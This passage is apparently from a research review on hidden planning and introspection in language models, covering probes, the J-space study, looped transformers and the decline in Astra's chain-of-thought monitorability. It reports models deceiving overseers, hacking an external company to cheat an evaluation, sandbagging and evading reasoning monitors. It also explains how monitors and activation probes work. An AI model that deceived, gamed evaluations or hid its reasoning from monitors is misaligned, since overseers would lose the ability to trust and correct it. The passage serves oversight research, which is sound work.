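If the remaining reasoning rarely changes the answer, ending it early can save tokens. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1's reasoning once their probe's confidence reached a set threshold, and used the probe's prediction as the answer. This saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU with a threshold of 95%, and 50% on GPQA with a threshold of 80%, keeping 97% of the model's accuracy in both cases. The paper's abstract instead reports savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA.

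Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to recognise when a model had moved from a temporary guess to its final answer. On ordinary mathematics problems, stopping GPT-OSS at the probe's first signal saved 39% of the tokens but kept only 89% of the model's accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. The probe also worked on other kinds of problem, though on logic puzzles it saved only 6% of the tokens and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

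These losses give a rough idea of how much the later reasoning helps. Some come from stopping before the model had found its answer, and others may come from losing a useful check. The experiments don't separate the two causes.

### Is an early answer a plan?

An early answer counts as forward planning only if its representation helps cause the final one. The best evidence that this can happen comes from *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, which used its probes both to read the models' activations and to steer them. Pushing the activations towards a different answer changed the final answer in many cases. Other results are less clear. Zhang and colleagues also shifted a model's preference by steering, but this did not reliably change the verdict it then wrote. Li and colleagues removed the direction for the correct answer's token from the activations. In the strongest effect they found,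 for one model on one task, this changed whether the model was right in 55% of cases. However, removing a token's direction from late layers may simply make the token harder to write.

For backward planning, the early answer would also have to shape the reasoning, as the hinted 4 shaped the 0.8. A model might instead settle on option B and then discuss all four options as it would have anyway. The same steering experiment tests this by replacing the early answer and leaving the model to write the steps in between. When the answer changed, the reasoning sometimes changed too, and included invented premises that supported the new answer. Models can therefore write reasoning to fit an answer that the prompt did not supply, although here the researchers had steered them towards that answer. Boppana and colleagues did not run such a test on R1 or GPT-OSS, so their evidence of performative reasoning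 shows that an answer can exist early, but not that the model wrote the text to reach it.

### Reports during and after the thinking

A chain of thought reads like a report made during the thinking. But the text a model writes after settling on its answer may be closer to the after-the-fact accounts that Ericsson and Simon trusted less. A model that already has its answer can write steps it didn't need, much as Russo and colleagues' students may have reconstructed steps when they saw a sum again.

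Researchers know whether a person is reporting thoughts during a task or after it, because they know when the task ended. A model's text can switch from one kind of report to the other without any visible sign. For example, R1 wrote "I need to recall the term," which sounds like a thought in progress, when its answer could already be read from its activations.

The comparison has limits. A model's later text can still change its answer, unlike an account a person gives after answering. Forgetting is also a less likely explanation for what a model leaves out. Nisbett and Wilson's students may never have noticed that "ocean–moon" influenced their choice of detergent, but Claude still had the hint in its prompt and was using it to choose the number it wrote.

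Scalena and colleagues could ask a model for its answer after every sentence of the same chain of thought, because each interruption took place in a separate run and left the original reasoning untouched. Repeating this throughout a problem works poorly with people, because an interruption may change how they continue.

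## Can a model report what it is working out internally?

Claude 3.5 Haiku said that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but it had used a different method. Its features combined a rough estimate of the total with the last digit, which came from something like a memorised table where 6 and 9 give 5.

Like Nisbett and Wilson's participants, Claude gave the explanation that an outsider would have guessed. It had presumably learned to add by predicting the answers to many sums, and to explain addition by reading people's explanations, and nothing in training forced its explanations to match its method. But the activations that produced 95 were still available to its attention heads when it explained its answer, so the example doesn't rule out that a model can report some other parts of its computation correctly.

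### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for such parts in several Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, and published the results in July as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They began with a test that psychologists use for conscious thoughts, whether a person can put them into words. To adapt this test to a model, they looked for activations that make the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later, across many different texts.

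Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change at one layer affects the end of the computation:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the final residual stream at the same token or a later one. The derivative is a matrix that records how much each entry of the second changes when a researcher nudges each entry of the first. The researchers averaged it over pairs of tokens in 1,000 passages of ordinary text. To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and convert the result into word probabilities:

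probabilities = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

W_U is the model's usual output matrix and norm is the rescaling that comes before it. Leaving out J_ℓ gives the logit lens.

The averaging separates what an activation represents from how the model is currently using it. When the model is asked how many legs a spider has, strengthening its "spider" activation makes "8" more likely. Across a thousand unrelated passages, effects like that should mostly cancel out, leaving the general tendency to say "spider".

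The lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so enough of these directions could add up to almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that can be made by adding positive amounts of a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation never explains more than 10% of the variation. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens returns mostly noise, and in the last few it returns the next token. In between, it often returns words that are in neither the prompt nor the output.

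The researchers tested this small component for five properties that people's conscious thoughts seem to have. The model should be able to report the component's contents, call them up on request, reason with them, use the same content in many ways, and do routine work without them. The list comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In this theory, the brain consists of many specialised processes working separately, and a thought becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that all of them can read. The researchers take no position on whether Claude experiences anything.

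### Naming a thought and holding one

In the simplest reporting test, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby" at every token, the model answered "Rugby". They acknowledge that this result is partly built into the method, because they chose the directions for their effect on what the model says.

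In a test of control, the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting. Halfway through the word "crookedly", the lens returned "orange". When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens returned "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". The model still copied the sentence correctly.

Much of this may be priming. Mentioning an item in the prompt brought it into the J-space nearly as often as telling the model to concentrate on it, and telling the model not to think about the item made little difference. The model was better at keeping the item out when the prompt called it irrelevant to the task. The arithmetic result is harder to explain as priming, because the prompt contained neither nine nor seven.

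In a related experiment, the researchers showed the model some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the lens. They also used a probe for the programming language, with its J-space component removed. The probe's reading hardly changed, although it changed a great deal when the model was shown real Python code. A report that draws on the J-space could therefore describe what someone has told the model to imagine, while the rest of the network goes on processing what is actually there.

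### Steps that never reach the page

The lens was built to find words the model might output, but it also finds intermediate steps that the model uses and never outputs. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to get from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight. The lens found "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps like this produced the answer that matched the new word 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

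Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the direction for "ant" does not already contain some "6". If it did, both swaps should work at the same layers.

The researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more than other representations of the same concept. They derived a direction for each concept without using the lens, split it into the part inside the J-space and the part outside, and repeated the exchanges with each part. The part outside accounted for around 93% of the variation in the first test and 85% to 90% in the second.

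| What the researchers exchanged | Naming an item: new item among the top five answers | Two-step question: answer changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's own directions | 88% | 60% |
| Only the part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Only the part outside it | 5% | 28% |
| Only the part outside it, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row is the most telling. Most of what the outside part achieved, it achieved by changing the J-space further on.

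The model can also use the same content for several purposes. The same swap of "France" for "China" changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across four kinds of concept, swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They changed answers about countries in 42 of 48 trials, but none about relations between numbers at normal strength. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

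Two of the examples involve planning. In one, the model was given the line "The soldier marched into the night" and ended its couplet with "the coming fight". "Fight" was already readable at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the ending became "the morning light". Both words rhyme with "night", so a stored rhyme sound can't explain the change, and the word before the rhyme also changed to fit. Most studies of open models lack this kind of comparison. But this is a single couplet, and the reported change covers only its last two words. The researchers also made the swap at every token, so the result doesn't show where the model kept its plan.

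In the other example, seven prompts asked the model to think of something and not reveal it yet. While the model was reading the request, the lens already ranked the answer it eventually gave at or near the top. This was usually not true of the base version, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. The sample is tiny and the researchers did not intervene on these early choices, but the results suggest that a model sometimes settles on an answer before it begins its reply.

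### What survives without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every token, except any that matched words the model was about to write. In the version that covered the most layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero. Scores hardly changed on tests of multiple-choice knowledge, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage. Performance on translation, summaries, sonnets and open-ended trivia questions fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

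Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that recalling simple facts doesn't involve the J-space. The trivia scores make this doubtful. Most of the tasks the model could still do without the J-space let it choose between options or copy from the text, so whether a task needs the J-space may depend as much on whether the model must produce an answer unaided as on whether it must reason.

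Mathematics problems were much less affected when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. The researchers attribute this to the model not having to hold a result internally once it has written it down. This fits the evidence that written reasoning can help a model reach its answer.

To study routine processing, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" in both tasks, but only naming the author depended on it, so finding a word in the J-space does not prove that the model is using it.

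The contrast was even sharper for line length. A model that continues a text with fixed-width lines has to track how many characters each line holds. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and altering any count in the J-space did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same alteration changed the answer from 46 to 65.

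### What the lens can miss

The lens has one direction per token, so it can only identify concepts that have a single-token name. "Blackmail" shows up as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues also tried a variant for whole words. For each of about 12,700 common words, it averages the model's activations just before the word would appear. With this variant, they could replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven and change a composer's nationality from Russian to German. But it sometimes shows the answer too early and misses the steps before it.

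A list of words also doesn't show how the words are related. If the lens returns "spider", "legs" and "eight", a reader can guess the relation, but a list of three moves in a plan wouldn't show their order or whether the model had accepted or rejected them. Some lists make no sense, and the researchers don't know whether these are noise or content they don't recognise.

They also do not claim that every plan must pass through the J-space. A habit that training has reinforced often enough might run without it, as line-breaking does.

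### A counterpart to short-term memory?

In Ericsson and Simon's theory, people can report what is in short-term memory, but fast or well-practised processes leave only their results there. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache cite Ericsson and Simon when they write that human introspection is real but mostly limited to slow, step-by-step thinking. They briefly suggest that the J-space has a similar limit and give Claude's account of how it adds numbers as an example, though they say the evidence is still thin.

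One of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments supports the comparison better than that example. For the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 appeared in the J-space before the answer, 49. Exchanging "doubled" for "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is correct for tripling. But exchanging the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, so the model seems to have done the first addition elsewhere and put only its result in the J-space. If Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in the same way, it would be able to report 95 but not how it got there, and would have to make up a method. This is conjecture, because the models differ, the lens is unreliable for small numbers, and nobody asked the model to explain itself.

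The J-space also seems to have a small capacity. As Sonnet 4.5 read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the lens at any time, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 appeared after the model had read only the first few, including words it had not yet reached. The model was evidently representing the category rather than remembering the individual words.

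People's later reports suffer because short-term memory fades within seconds. A transformer keeps its earlier activations for as long as the text is in its context, so a late report need not be worse than an early one, though it isn't clear that models use them when reporting. The researchers asked a model what tense a passage was in before it read the passage, and the word "past" appeared in the lens as it read. This is like telling people in advance what to watch for. Claude, by contrast, was asked about its addition afterwards.

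A model can also leave out something it is able to report. The researchers found choices on which Sonnet 4.5 had a clear preference, such as between animal welfare and cheap food, and started its reply with the option it liked less. "BUT" then appeared strongly in the lens, but in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had been given. In another case, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "fake" at the word "add", before the model's text hinted at deception.

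Having to explain a decision can change what a person decides. Gurnee and colleagues found a related effect when training a model. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that drew on Anthropic's written principles. They then tested it, without interruptions, on cases in which an agent had fabricated a software bug and had to summarise its progress. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing directions for words such as "ethical" and "truth" from the J-space brought the score back to 0.22. Training the model's reflections had changed its behaviour even when it wasn't asked to reflect, which is hard to explain if its reports and its decisions have nothing in common.

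### Does this amount to a workspace?

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the study and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues). Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, were enthusiastic but listed differences between brains and models. A brain sustains a thought through loops of activity, whereas a transformer passes each token through its layers once. In people, a stimulus enters the workspace all at once or not at all, and the draft Dehaene and Naccache first read had not shown this for the J-space.

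Gurnee and colleagues responded with new experiments. In one, they blended two country names in the model's input. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, while layers from about a third of the way up settled on one country or the other. Another experiment adapted a psychological test of deliberate control. The model read a sentence that implied France without naming it, and had to name a different country. Removing "France" from the earlier J-space layers made the model about five times as likely to answer "France" by mistake, but hardly affected its ability to name France when asked to. The model seems to need an accessible representation of the word to avoid saying it.

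Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, accept that some representations are unusually accessible to report and reasoning, but they are less sure that these form one system. Representations used for arithmetic and for creative writing might be accessible through separate mechanisms that have little influence on each other. The lens would pick out influential representations of either kind, because it selects directions for their effect on what the model says. They also point out that the theory's workspace connects specialised modules, and that the study does not show that Claude has any.

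Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, sets aside the question of a workspace but is convinced by the narrower claim that models store intermediate results in a form that many later computations can use. His team replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model whose activations outsiders can examine, unlike Claude's. In the replication, however, swapping the final answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step on some prompts. This could happen if "France" and "Paris" both drew on a general representation of Frenchness, so that the model didn't need two separate steps. Nanda considers this explanation unlikely for the original results, where the intermediate step took effect earlier than the final answer.

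### Noticing an inserted thought

In most of these experiments, the model had no indication of interference. In another kind of test, researchers insert a concept into a model's activations and ask whether it detects anything unusual. They know exactly what they inserted, so they can check the model's report directly, whereas Nisbett and Wilson could check people's reports only indirectly.

Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations. While the model read this message, they inserted a single direction, such as the one for "lightning". The model named the inserted concept in 54% of trials. This fell to 9% when they disabled the 1% of attention heads that seem most specialised in passing J-space content between tokens. Disabling random heads did not lower the rate.

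These figures measure identification, which is easier than detection. The researchers began the model's reply with a claim to have found a thought, so the model only had to supply the word. When nothing had been inserted, this format in effect required a false alarm. The model's most likely answer was then "elephant", which had been prominent in the lens as the model read the question.

A test of detection has to let the model answer no, and has to include trials with no inserted thought, so that the rate of yes answers can be compared with and without an insertion. A model that said yes in 60% of trials with an inserted thought and 55% of trials without one would show little ability to detect insertions. The reply in this experiment always claimed a detection, so it can't be used to estimate either rate.

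A model could also answer correctly by inferring the inserted thought from its own text. If the insertion made it write about storms, for example, it could guess "lightning", as any reader could. That is unlikely here, because the insertion did not make the model write "lightning" earlier in its reply. An outsider with the same transcript could not have guessed the word, so the answer passes Nisbett and Wilson's test for drawing on something internal.

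However, the model could report the word without noticing that it had been inserted. The inserted direction makes "lightning" more likely wherever a word of that sort would fit, and the prepared reply ended at such a point. The model that named rugby was in the same position, and nobody had asked it about implanted thoughts. To test whether the model notices the insertion, researchers could repeat it and ask for any word that comes to mind. If "lightning" came up just as often, the original report would show only that the word was available, not that the model had recognised it as foreign.

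The same approach could test whether models can report their plans. Researchers could internally replace "fight" with "light" at the start of the second line, stop the model before the rhyme and ask which word it was planning to use. To rule out a guess from the text, they would need to compare its answer with that of a copy that read the same words without the replacement.

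## How far can a model plan without writing anything down?

A language model can hold a plan in its activations for as long as the text stays in its context, but its number of layers limits how many steps it can take to work that plan out without writing anything down. This limit gives a model a reason to write out hard reasoning, where people can read it. In 2026, however, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their newest models could solve much more without writing.

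### Why silent steps run out

In a transformer, each layer works on the output of the layers below it. In a model with 80 layers, a chain of dependent steps between the prompt and the next token can therefore pass through at most 80 layers.

Later tokens can build on earlier activations, but this doesn't lengthen the chain. An attention head in layer 61 can read an earlier position's activations from after layer 60, but nothing the model computed there in higher layers. If a result first appears after layer 60, every later token can use it only from layer 61 onwards, which leaves 20 layers to build on it. Another thousand tokens would let the model do more work in parallel, but the longest chain would still be 80 layers.

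A longer chain has to pass through the text. The token that the model writes after its last layer enters the first layer at the next position, and the climb starts again. An answer that follows T tokens of reasoning can therefore depend on a chain of up to

(T + 1) · L layers

where L is the number of layers. With 80 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is about 80,000. But the passage is narrow. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17, bits of information, whereas an activation consists of thousands of numbers. A model that needs many dependent steps has to put something about them into words, which is a good reason to expect the chain of thought on a hard problem to be informative.

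The limit applies to steps that depend on one another, not to the total amount of work. Adding 16 numbers one at a time takes 15 additions in sequence, but adding them in pairs, then pairing the results, takes only four rounds. A network can do all the additions in a round at once, so a problem that takes a person a long time may need few layers. Search benefits less from this parallel work. A game with 30 possible moves per turn has 729 million sequences of six turns, far too many to follow at once. A player has to use early results to decide which lines to continue, and those decisions come one after another.

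### Two steps on the way to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" through a short chain of steps that it doesn't write down. In Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals in general. The Texas features and the capital-name features then jointly promote "Austin". The model has to find the state before it can find the state's capital, but it can prepare to name a capital while it is finding the state.

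The researchers checked this by suppressing one group at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the features for naming a capital, and Claude named the capitals of other states. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. They also replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". Some replacements that were not US states also worked, but the researchers had to amplify those features more.

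The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. Claude could have learned it from texts that mention the two cities together. The swap shows that the two-step route can determine the answer, but not how much each route contributed to the original "Austin". A test that only counts correct answers can't distinguish the two routes, and a model may need only one step to answer a question that appears to require two.

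### Longer problems

The J-space study found that newer Claude models also take hidden middle steps, but two-step questions are short. Researchers measure harder problems by how long they take people. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that Astra, released in September 2026, has a time horizon of around 30 minutes on mathematics problems with no chain of thought. This is far above the trend for OpenAI's earlier models. AISI had only a short time for testing, and it warned that the figure might be inflated because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI does not offer the public a mode with reasoning switched off, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

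Anthropic found a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) cites the system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and calls Mythos 5.2 "much more capable" than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the finding presumably applies to both.

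A model with a 30-minute horizon may silently take fewer steps than a person takes in half an hour. A person works through a problem mostly one step at a time, and spends some of that time recalling formulas and correcting slips. A model may recognise the type of problem at once, or do in parallel what a person does in sequence. The horizon measures how much a model can do without leaving a written trace, which is what matters for oversight, but it is weak evidence of how many steps the model takes in sequence.

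### Running the same layers again

Developers can add silent steps by stacking more layers, which makes the model larger. Recurrent depth, also called looping, instead sends the activations through the same block of layers several times before the model writes a token. If a model has a layers before the block, k layers in it and c after it, and runs the block r times, then

depth = a + r · k + c

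A model that stores only 40 layers can have a depth of 100 if it runs the first 10 once, the next 20 as a block four times, and the last 10 once. It still has to do the computation of 100 layers.

Looping may also help with chains like the one from Dallas to Austin, where a model has to identify Texas before it can look up the state's capital. If the layers that store the capital come before the layer where Texas appears, an ordinary transformer can't go back to them, but a looped one runs them again on the next pass.

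*OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese explainer, cites two earlier results. In a 2025 Google paper, a block of k layers run L times performed nearly as well as an ordinary model with k × L layers on many reasoning tasks. In another experiment, a model with 3.5 billion parameters matched one with about 50 billion when its central block ran enough times.

A looped model still has to write a token at the end of each run. Looping raises the limit on silent steps, but the limit stays fixed as long as each pass reads only what earlier positions had produced by the same stage. A design that also carried its full internal state from one token to the next, much as the recurrent Sokoban agents do between moves, would have no such limit. It could reason indefinitely in a form nobody can read directly. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts*, calls this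 kind of dense internal language by its common name, "neuralese".

### The dispute over Astra

Two days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the model used recurrent depth and would therefore reveal less of its thinking. Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"* (2026) describes the reaction, including fears that the technique was a step towards models with opaque reasoning.

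The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was less worried about Astra itself than about what might follow, because a developer that has started looping can keep adding passes until written reasoning no longer matters. He was thinking of a case in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation. Greenblatt helped investigate and said the investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought.

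OpenAI has not published Astra's design. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, as 凤凰网 also reports. If so, Astra can take at most about twice as many dependent steps per token as GPT-4 could in 2023. That is a small gain compared with the thousandfold increase that writing 1,000 tokens allows. Some of the early critics said they were relieved. Pachocki also said he wanted to keep confused reporting from starting a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

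Astra's reasoning did become less legible, whatever the cause. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. OpenAI tested this by giving one monitor the chain of thought, another the model's actions, and a third both, then measuring how much misbehaviour each one caught. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's finding of a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. Even the monitor that saw both the chain of thought and the actions did significantly worse with Astra than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths.

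OpenAI also measured how well its models could control the form of their reasoning when told to. Astra succeeded in 60.9% of chains of thought that were 750 to 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. A low score is reassuring because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it.

OpenAI's safety overview of Astra reports some more reassuring results. The model could evade monitors of its chain of thought under adversarial conditions, mostly when testers had instructed it to, but OpenAI reports no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text. When testers asked the model to solve extra mathematics problems unnoticed, a monitor with the full record always detected them. OpenAI infers that the risk may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. That is less reassuring the more a model can do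 without writing out its reasoning, and AISI's estimate suggests that this ability is growing quickly.

OpenAI attributes the decline to greater capability and denies that looping or direct training pressure on the chain of thought caused it. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, also doubts that looping is the cause. He argues that better models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need to write less down. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody calls Sol harder to interpret for that reason.

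This explains why the reasoning got shorter, but not why monitors did worse at most output lengths. Critics add that the drop was larger than the trend in capabilities would predict. The clearest test would compare Astra with a version trained the same way but without looping, which only OpenAI could build. Anthropic's finding about Mythos 5.2 suggests that models can improve at silent problem-solving without looping, unless Mythos 5.2 also loops its layers. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) also describes a wider trend, in which several properties that make AI systems monitorable weakened in AISI's pre-release tests.

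OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It has not said what the limit is.

### Solving a problem and planning an action

Most of this evidence is about solving problems, and neither of the main results counts as planning. Claude takes two steps to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, first identifying Texas and then Austin, but it uses both to produce the very next token. A model that answers a mathematics problem straight away writes no earlier words that it could shape to prepare for the answer.

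Extra layers or loops would help with some kinds of planning more than others. Keeping the word "rabbit" available while writing a line takes little depth, so they would hardly matter there. Comparing several courses of action and their consequences takes many dependent steps. A model that can do more of these steps internally could choose between plans without writing any of them down, but a high score in mathematics doesn't show that it does.

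In one of OpenAI's tests, testers told Astra to do badly on an evaluation on purpose without revealing it, and OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch this reliably. To underperform on purpose, a model has to keep an aim throughout its answer and act on it. But the aim came from the prompt, so the test shows that Astra can carry out a plan without stating it, not that it forms such plans. Performative reasoning doesn't establish planning either, because an answer that exists early may not affect the text that follows. A direct test would be to find the model's representation of a later action, replace it, and check whether the model's earlier actions change.

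Long tasks also limit how much of a plan can stay unwritten. An agent that works for hours writes commands and code and reads the results. All of this text re-enters the model at its first layer, so the agent can extend its plan from what it has already done, even if its chain of thought never mentions the plan. Its actions then form a partial record of the plan, although the plan's purpose may not be clear from any single action.

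### Monitors that read activations

If written reasoning becomes less informative, developers can look at activations directly. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, treats activations as one of five sources of evidence for oversight, alongside behaviour, chains of thought, memory systems and training for honesty. The report is based partly on interviews with 25 experts.

The simplest monitor is a linear probe that runs while the model works:

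alarm if σ(w · h + b) > threshold

The function σ turns the probe's score into a number between 0 and 1. Running the probe takes far less computation than having a second language model read everything. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) used probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. The company found a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour and says its probes can detect the behaviour in real time and at scale. Such a signal is enough for an alarm, but it doesn't show that models know they are reward hacking, because a probe could pick it up whether or not the model represents what it is doing as cheating.

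A probe that flags misconduct is hard to use when misconduct is rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 involves misconduct, and a probe catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million actions, it would raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Probes also need labeled examples to learn from, and a plan that never appeared in the text or led to an action would be hard to label.

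Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words. The team also helps investigate incidents, which often depends on working out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey warns that people may catch fewer problems by reading models' outputs and written reasoning, and says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations.
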